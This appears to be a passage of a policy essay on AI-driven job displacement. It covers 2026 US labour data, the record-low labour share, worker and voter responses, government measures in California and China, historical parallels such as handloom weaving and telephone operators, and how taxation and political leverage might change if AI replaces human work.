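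Employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role, because investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) argues that labor data don't support the employers' explanation. Even if AI caused all of these cuts, they would average about 13,000 a month, while US employers have recently laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. But the count also misses the fall in junior hiring, the effect that payroll data show most clearly, because a firm that leaves a junior post unfilled has no job cut to announce.

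### Unemployment and productivity

US unemployment fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, but the number of people in work hardly changed. By Carbonaro's figures, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, to 6.9 million. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 1 million.

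Carbonaro quotes economists who attribute the smaller labour force to ageing and immigration. A graduate who gives up looking for work also leaves the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate even though the graduate has not found a job.

Hiring is slow as well. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, by the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), but cut 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing employment grow. Totals like these can't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, migration or the business cycle. The forecasts Carbonaro collects put unemployment in 2027 between 4.1 and 4.5 percent, so forecasters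 do not expect mass displacement next year.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour worked should be rising unusually fast. According to official figures, it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the 1940s. This is evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. Productivity also moves with the business cycle, and building data centres takes a lot of labour before the AI they run can save any.

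### The labour share

American workers' share of national income is at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on track to be the first year in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. Each percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year, or about $2,000 per worker. Profits have grown much faster than pay. Pay has not collapsed, but hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November, while inflation was 3.7 percent.

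Another official measure of labor's share, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, also the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two figures have different denominators, so the gap between them does not mean that labor's share fell suddenly over the summer.

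AI can't have started the decline in labor's share of US national income. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions, dominant firms and earlier automation.

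AI may already be adding to the fall in labour's share of income without displacing many people. Companies that sell chips and computing power are making very large profits from the AI boom, and those profits lower labour's share even if no worker loses a job. If the boom ended, the share could recover for a while. Data on income shares can't show whether a fall comes from these profits or from machines taking over workers' tasks.

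### Opinion, strikes, votes and violence

Fear of AI is much more common than job loss from it. In the survey Kinder cites, nearly eight in ten Americans expected fewer jobs, and other surveys have had similar results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

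Workers who already had strong unions have won limits on the technology:

- **Screenwriters** struck for 148 days in 2023. Their contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI.
- **Las Vegas hotel and casino workers** won contracts in 2023 that include severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job.
- **Dockworkers** on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and kept their ban on fully automated terminals.

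The young people whom AI seems to affect most are much harder to organise. Someone who isn't hired has no colleagues, union or workplace to strike at, and usually can't tell whether AI was the reason. These young people are therefore badly placed to punish a broken promise, as in the simpler version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Voters have acted most clearly against data centres. On 3 November 2026, there were 41 local votes in ten US states on restricting them, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of anger about lost work, though people worried about their jobs may have voted the same way.

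There have been a few violent attacks. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The same month someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, leaving a note that opposed data centres. Neither attack injured anyone. Crowds also burned driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025, though the Los Angeles protests were about immigration raids. These crimes are serious but isolated, whereas the Swing rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in half a year.

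### What governments have enacted

Governments have so far done more to regulate how employers use AI than to compensate people who lose work to it. The table lists existing measures, including some that governments adopted for other reasons but that could help displaced workers.

| Measure | Date | Who backed it | What it does | Aimed at AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 947 | Signed 30 September 2026 | California's union federation | Requires a human check on automated dismissals | Yes |
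| California Senate Bill 951 | Signed 30 September 2026 | California's union federation | Adds information about AI to mass-layoff notices | Yes |
| Chinese employment guidelines | Published 23 October 2026 | State Council (China's cabinet) | Ask firms to limit and cushion job losses from AI | Yes |
| Singapore's jobseeker support | From April 2025 | Government | Pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose low- or middle-paid jobs | Partly |
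| US grants for short job courses | Law of July 2025, in force from July 2026 | Republican majority in Congress | Extends student grants to courses of 8 to 15 weeks | No |
| US accounts for children | Law of July 2025 | Republican majority in Congress | Invests $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | No |

The California laws deal with information and procedure. The first requires employers who rely mainly on an automated system to dismiss someone to have a person corroborate the decision, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The second covers layoffs caused wholly or substantially by AI replacing jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of the costs and possible penalties. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory, but neither law pays anything to workers who lose their jobs. The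 Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a requirement that public colleges create AI training, and mentions a May 2026 executive order on preparing workers for disruption.

Layoff notices are useful for tracking automation only if employers answer accurately. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and for months afterwards no employer answered yes. Firms seem more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when talking to investors than when filling in a government form.

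China's guidelines go further because they try to influence how fast firms adopt AI. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), they contain 18 tasks in six areas, including early warning of employment risks, training, and better social security for people in flexible work. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that they give priority to AI in dangerous work or where labour is short, and call for careful control of its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries. Zhang and Fan's *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) adds that, under the guidelines, high-impact AI projects should be assessed for their risk to jobs.

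EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) describes the government as "asking" employers to give notice and help people move to new jobs. Chinese firms have good reason to take such a request seriously, since officials influence their permits and loans. Arbitrators have also ruled, in a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, that replacing a worker's job with AI did not by itself justify ending the contract. The government faced mass protests by laid-off workers in 2002 and might well act to prevent more, as the threat model predicts, but the guidelines also present AI as a source of new jobs.

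The United States has cut back wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job. The main federal scheme, for workers aged 50 and over, stopped taking new groups in 2022, along with Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme it belonged to. Tax policy has also favoured machines, because a July 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the first year.

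AI companies have mainly paid for worker training. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an academy that a teachers' union runs to train its members to use AI. The sum is tiny compared with what these companies spend on computing.

### What remains a proposal

The larger proposals have not become law. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on firms that replace workers with machines. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, an idea similar to Alaska's oil dividend.

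AI Frontiers sets out the most detailed insurance plan. It would cover freelancers as well as employees, and base payments on past earnings and the chance of finding another job. Firms that use a lot of AI would contribute more, though according to the plan this could discourage small firms from adopting AI. People who earned more than $400,000 a year within five years of claiming would repay part of their benefits. Very few claimants would earn that much, so the repayments would raise little money.

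The plan would require someone to decide which job losses AI caused, and a similar requirement hampered Trade Adjustment Assistance. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem by paying people whatever the reason for their layoff. But either kind of insurance would miss most of the people behind the 19 percent shortfall, because they were never hired and so have no layoff to claim for. Reaching them would take a benefit that does not depend on past work, or support for employers who hire and train beginners.

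## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

With US unemployment at 4.0 percent, current data can't show how a country would cope if AI displaced many millions of people, so writers on AI turn to history, usually a short version of it. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) points out that popular books on automation tend to include one chapter of economic history, which moves from centuries of poverty to the British Industrial Revolution and ends with cheaper goods and more jobs. Official reports include even less history. Britain's Future of Work Commission called the past the best guide to the future but covered everything since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. An earlier version of the paper calls the resulting picture "overly optimistic".

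Their main reason is that national totals don't show what happened to individuals. When British bootmaking mechanised in the nineteenth century, it lost about 150,000 jobs and gained about 142,000, but the people who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones. Hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, most of them women. Machines destroyed that work, few new jobs replaced it, and the loss lasted at least into the 1830s.

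Longer histories are also evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Sailing ships carried cargo long after steamships were introduced, and water still powered many American factories at the end of the nineteenth century.

### Speed

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job, as long as it shrinks no faster than people leave it. If working lives last about 45 years, retirement removes a little over 2 percent of workers a year. The table compares that rate with two past declines, the recent fall in young workers' employment, and a forecast. The weaver numbers are the statistician G. H. Wood's estimates, and the farm numbers are rounded from official statistics.

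| Work | Period | Change | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work in the United States | 1900 to 1970 | About 12 million workers to 3.5 million | Just under 2 percent |
| Handloom weaving in British cotton | 1825 to 1850 | About 240,000 weavers to 43,000 | Nearly 7 percent |
| People aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | 11 percent fewer | About 3 percent |
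| Entry-level white-collar jobs, in Dario Amodei's forecast | Five years | Half of them gone | 13 percent |

American farming shrank slowly enough for most of the change to happen between generations, as farmers retired and their children took other jobs. Handloom weaving shrank too fast for that. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes weavers in mid-century Manchester working 18-hour days to survive as their pay collapsed. Even across the cotton trade, which had become one of Britain's largest industries, real wages did not rise for decades, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

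Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This did not happen within one year. If it happened within five, it would be about twice as fast as the collapse of handloom weaving and would affect far more people. Other well-known figures are estimates of what machines could do, not forecasts of when employers will use them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for example, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs are potentially automatable, though later studies produced lower numbers.

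The best argument that AI will take decades to change the economy is that earlier technologies did, even after they clearly worked. Steam added little to British growth before 1830. Electricity reached factories in the late nineteenth century, but Vickers and Ziebarth date the fastest American productivity growth to between 1940 and 1970, after firms had reorganised their shop floors around it. Firms will also have to reorganise to use AI.

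However, a company that wants to use AI doesn't need to build a power station or lay a railway. Computers raised productivity much sooner than steam did, and Kishtainy thinks AI may raise it faster than earlier technologies, though not as fast as the most optimistic forecasts predict. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting the software that a firm's old procedures depend on.

The very fast shocks in history came from slumps and political decisions rather than inventions. German unemployment roughly doubled between 1930 and early 1932, and China's state firms laid off about 30 million people within a few years. Both shocks overwhelmed the support meant to handle them. If AI displaces people as fast as Amodei expects, these are better comparisons than the threshing machine. The comparison with a slump is imperfect, though, because most employers in a slump eventually want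 their workers back.

### New work for displaced people

Telephone operators are the best-documented case of people losing an office job to a machine. At the job's peak in the 1920s, about 4 percent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women in the US workforce, or roughly 120,000, worked as operators, according to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the telephone network.

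*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that automating telephone exchanges did not reduce employment among later cohorts of young women, because demand grew for clerical workers and less skilled service workers. But the existing operators were, ten years later, more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or to have left the labour force.

AI has so far had the opposite effect, as employers have kept experienced workers and hired fewer beginners. That is easier on people who already have jobs, but it shifts the harm to new workers, the group that adjusted best in the 1930s. A school-leaver who could no longer become an operator could learn to type. AI does both clerical work and much of the work people might train for instead, so it is less clear what beginners could turn to now.

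*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in how many tasks it could take over. Weaving machines and calculators each took over a narrow task, and people moved on to more complex ones. A machine that can do almost any mental task can also do the new tasks it creates. The paper adds that people and firms will stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to acquire, so human skills may decline before AI can fully replace them.

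In a simple simulation that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. While many tasks still need people, cheap machine output makes human work more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them. Rising wages would therefore not prove Kulveit and colleagues wrong, and if the simulation is right, a government that waits for wages to fall before acting will act too late.

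Kishtainy is more sceptical, because much of the economy is physical, and a machine that took over all work would have to cut hair and soothe toddlers. New kinds of work have also appeared after every earlier wave, and from the later nineteenth century they appeared quickly enough to raise wages. But British output per worker rose for decades before wages followed in the middle of the nineteenth century, so a weaver who was thirty in 1810 would have been old by then.

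Some workers may also be unable to get the jobs that exist. Schneider and Vipond found that access to new jobs depended on sex, age, education and place. Governments have mostly responded by offering training, but a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that favours training admits it has had relatively little success. Poor countries have a different problem. Vickers and Ziebarth note that countries have usually escaped poverty by moving people from farms into factories and then into services, and automation could remove the factory step before today's poor countries reach it.

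### Who would pay

Support funded by payroll contributions gets harder to finance as people lose work, because the contribution rate needed to balance the fund rises faster than unemployment. General taxation has a similar weakness. About a third of US federal revenue comes from payroll taxes and about half from the personal income tax, which also falls mainly on wages.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 40 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

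| Situation | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are 60 of 100 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Wages fall to 30 of 100 | 12 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| Wages fall to the same share, but output grows to 150 | 18 | 15.75 | 33.75 |

If output didn't grow, the government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15 to about 26 percent to collect as much as before. If output grew by a third, the government could keep its tax rates the same, though it would also have more people to support. So Bruenig's claim that productive technology makes support easier to afford is right only if growth is strong or governments change what they tax.

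*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) groups the options by how far automation goes, from AI as a tool in people's hands, through full automation of some essential tasks, to full automation of all of them. This is a sensible way to think about it, since a wage tax can work well while AI is a tool and raises almost nothing once AI does everything. The main alternatives each have a drawback:

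- **Capital:** owners can move money to other countries or into forms that are harder to tax. They can't easily move land, power plants or a finished data centre.
- **Consumption:** a sales tax raises money however people got their income, but it also takes back part of any benefit. With a 20 percent tax, a benefit of 100 buys goods worth about 83 before tax.
- **AI profits:** in textbook theory, taxing the extra profit a company makes from lack of competition does little to discourage the use of its product. It raises nothing if competition keeps profits low. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares taxes on such profits with taxes on workers.
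- **AI use:** *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. This would raise money even from a company that reports no profit, but would make useful AI more expensive.

This would have a partial precedent in the Old Poor Law, which raised its money from property, so a parish did not lose its tax base when its labourers lost their work. Farmers could still struggle to pay, as they did in Cholesbury.

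Countries without AI companies of their own are in the weakest position. Suppose a firm in such a country replaces a wage bill of 100 with AI that it rents from abroad for 40, and the workers find no other jobs. The government loses the 40 it collected in tax on their wages. The firm's profit rises by 60, and a 25 percent tax on that brings in 15, so the government's net loss is 25. If the AI company raises its price to 90, the firm gains only 10, the government collects 2.5, and its net loss is 37.5. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* describes a 2025 study of this situation by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, in which the supplier's pricing affects how widely firms adopt AI and what displaced workers can earn.

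These governments could tax what foreign companies earn from local customers. France introduced such a tax in 2019, charging large digital companies 3 percent, and the United States responded by threatening tariffs. Under the Old Poor Law, justices could tax one parish to support another's poor, but no similar power exists between countries.

### Whether people would still have leverage

Even if governments can help people displaced by AI, they may have less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became responsive to their citizens largely because they depended on them to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend their rights even when nobody was threatening revolt.

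The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from 2025, draws an analogy with oil. A government that relies on oil revenue earns little by educating its people, and one that relied on taxes from AI companies would earn even less from educating them, since AI could also replace the people who pump the oil. Norway gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so a steep rise in that share would be an early sign of the problem.

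AI could also weaken the threat of revolt. In the worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's threat model, the poor had 40 out of 100 and would have had 60 after a revolt, so the elite had to offer them another 20 permanently. If a revolt would leave the poor with only 40, they would gain nothing by revolting and the elite would not need to concede anything. AI could bring this about by making revolts more destructive, for example if foreign companies responded by switching off the AI that ran the economy. It could also make revolts more likely to fail. If a failed revolt left the poor with nothing, a two-in-three chance of 60 would be worth only 40 on average.

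But displaced people also have less to lose.

| Income of the poor without a revolt | Income after a revolt | Permanent transfer needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | None |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

If displacement halves the income of the poor, a revolt worth 40 becomes attractive again and the elite must offer 20, as before. People lose their leverage only if AI reduces what they could win by revolting at least as fast as it reduces what they earn. That seems most likely where the government can automate its security forces. In the earlier example, a one-in-three chance that soldiers refuse to fire gave the elite an expected loss of 200, the same as the permanent transfer. If AI-controlled weapons and surveillance cut that chance to one in thirty, the expected loss would fall to 20.

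*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) adds automation to a model of revolt. Firms replace workers with machines, which raises capital's share of income and makes revolt more likely. A government that represents the owners of capital can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income or repressing workers. As automation spreads, redistribution becomes more expensive because preventing revolt takes larger transfers to workers, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As a result, the government eventually turns to repression, even if it redistributed at first, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

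This reverses a common reading of the history, in which a stronger threat produces more generous reform. In this model, owners can meet a weak threat with cheap redistribution, but they do better to repress a strong one. That would fit Hungary in 1919 better than Norway. But the result depends heavily on repression having a fixed cost, which Acemoglu and colleagues assume because a government needs trained and willing forces whatever threat it faces. Repressing a whole population might cost much more than repressing a few miners.

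Governments responded differently in the historical cases that accompany the model. Mexico's government repressed miners who feared displacement, American authorities found new ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil responded to land protests in the 1990s with redistribution and some repression. The cases show that governments had choices, but there are far too few of them to test the model.

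### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since their rulers do not need most people's taxes. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor.

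Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the opposition each ruler faced. Oman's sultan faced an organised movement trying to take over the central government, and used welfare to reduce its support. Comparing countries worldwide, they found that oil-rich states facing such movements had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than other oil states over the next 15 years. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats in countries without oil, which had less money to spend. Countries that face serious opposition may differ in other ways too, but the finding suggests that rulers can be generous to people whose work they don't need if they fear those people.

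The Intelligence Curse accepts this but doubts that it would help people displaced by AI. Rulers who make concessions under threat could take them back, and AI would help them spot opponents early and use drones to defeat an armed uprising. Eibl and Hertog expect such welfare to last, because withdrawing it gives the opposition something to rally around. Their evidence covers decades in which rulers still depended on human police, so it can't settle what would happen if rulers no longer needed them.

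The size of the payment also matters. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) shows that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict while sharing a small part can trigger it, and that paying people directly prevents conflict most effectively. This fits the warning that a small concession can reveal weakness without satisfying anyone.

### Replies to the leverage argument

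People in most rich countries can already vote, whether or not their labour is useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, in reply to worries about disempowerment, that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs. Evidence from oil-producing countries gives this some support. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

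Pensioners are an even better example of how votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. They are numerous, do little paid work and pose little threat of violent revolt, yet democracies pay them more than any other group. This protection depends partly on workers expecting to draw a pension themselves. Workers would feel less solidarity with a group they did not expect to join. If AI threatens most jobs, many more people will expect to be displaced.

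However, the owners of AI could take the vote away. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to a democracy, they find that the owners of capital come to support a coup as capital accumulates. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, since Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. But all those democracies needed their workers, so the record may be a poor guide to one that doesn't.

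Voters could also use their power earlier, to slow automation. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a country with one vote per person automates less than the market would, because most people live mainly on wages. In the same model, a country where votes follow wealth may automate too much. China's employment guidelines show that a government without competitive elections may also want to slow automation.

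AI also threatens people who are better placed to resist than farm labourers were. Lawyers, accountants, civil servants and programmers have savings, professional associations and friends in government, and they vote more than most people. But the threat may not lead them all to the same politics. In a survey in four countries, *What is Work For?* (2026) found that workers who expected AI to take their job leaned further towards redistribution if they valued work for its status or its contribution to the community. Among those who valued contributing to the community, the shift was small, at 0.12 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of worry. The link is only a correlation, and people who already favour redistribution may worry more about losing their jobs.

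Existing programmes also have defenders, but these groups protect the benefits they already receive. Pension lobbies have no particular reason to demand a benefit for a 23-year-old who has never been hired, and might oppose one that competed for the same money.

The leverage argument is more convincing about autocracies than established democracies, and about new support than existing support. Even The Intelligence Curse treats democracy as probably necessary for avoiding the outcome it describes. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the danger is that people slowly lose influence while elections continue but matter less, and that historical cases in which rulers refused or withdrew the vote would not show this.

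### Capacity to help and to watch

A government may want to help but fail to reach people in time. In 1795, parishes could top up incomes within weeks because overseers already knew every family, and Germany later built its unemployment insurance on existing sickness offices. Vickers and Ziebarth emphasize a state's ability to change rules quickly without becoming arbitrary. They credit Parliament with this ability during the Industrial Revolution, though the same flexibility let landowners enclose the commons.

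Modern governments are far better equipped to respond than earlier ones were. In spring 2020 the US Treasury made about 80 million payments within three weeks of the law that authorised them, using tax records it already held. Unemployment offices had to check each claim, so many people waited weeks or months. Workers displaced by AI would face the same delays if benefits depended on proving why someone had lost a job. Poorer states lack the records to send payments or check claims quickly.

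The records governments use to pay people also make it easy to watch them. Chinese officials who used dibao to keep track of potential troublemakers had to send staff on home visits, and AI could do much of that work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues raise a related problem with redistribution. A government depends on its taxpayers, but that dependence reverses when people live on its payments instead. Using the state to fix the economy therefore makes it more important to keep the state honest.

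How a benefit works affects this risk. An official who can stop a family's payment after a home visit has much more power over it than one who sends every resident the same amount, as Alaska does. A flat payment costs more for the same reduction in poverty, but it also makes recipients more independent of officials. A government determined to punish its opponents could still exclude them from a flat payment.

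### When order or conflict is more likely

The past cases suggest several conditions that affect the outcome.

| Orderly adaptation is more likely when | Conflict is more likely when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced people can reach other work | They have nowhere else to go | The link between threshing machines and riots was a third as strong near manufacturing towns |
| Support is already law when the shock arrives | Governments only promise it, or cut it during the slump | Norway kept its eight-hour law and delayed the promised pensions; the Nazi vote rose more in German cities that cut more |
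| Revenue holds up when jobs disappear | Each job loss raises the cost for those still paying | The dispute over unemployment contributions broke up Germany's coalition in 1930 |
| Displaced people have votes and organisations that can bargain | They have neither | Norway's Labour Party turned to parliament after the voting system became fairer; the Swing labourers had no vote and no other way to press their demands |
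| Payments are large and follow known rules | Payments are small, or go to whoever makes trouble | Cordella and Onder's analysis of oil revenue; resentment over dibao in China |

The evidence on German cities is probably the strongest. The result about manufacturing towns is only a correlation, but it fits what happened to American farm workers, who had cities to move to. The lesson about revenue rests on one German and one British government.

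Repression is hard to place in the table because it can suppress unrest without any adaptation. A country where AI makes force cheap might have neither reform nor visible conflict, while many people are poor and have no way to complain.

The speed of displacement also affects how much these conditions matter. If displacement is slow, a government has time to change its tax base, and some of the fall in jobs can happen through retirement. If it is fast, existing laws matter more, because a parliament that starts drafting a benefit after unemployment has doubled will be doing so while revenue falls and parties blame each other. By that standard, the United States is well placed on votes but poorly placed on support for people who have never worked, and its tax system depends heavily on wages.

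### The problem with so few cases

The strongest objection is that there are only a handful of cases and they are not independent. Governments after 1917 were reacting to the same revolution and copying each other's laws. Britain's insurance scheme borrowed from Germany's. The list may also omit countries where many people were displaced but neither reform nor unrest followed.

Studies within countries weaken the objection, because thousands of English parishes and hundreds of German constituencies provide enough observations to test whether machines caused riots or insurance won votes. But in all of these places employers still needed most people to work, and governments needed them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Comparing these places can't show what happens when that stops being true.

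Schneider and Vipond, who want more use of history, write that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and modern statistical methods could not have predicted the transformations of the next century. They conclude that people should look further back for a shock of the right size, but history may not contain one if AI comes to do nearly all work.
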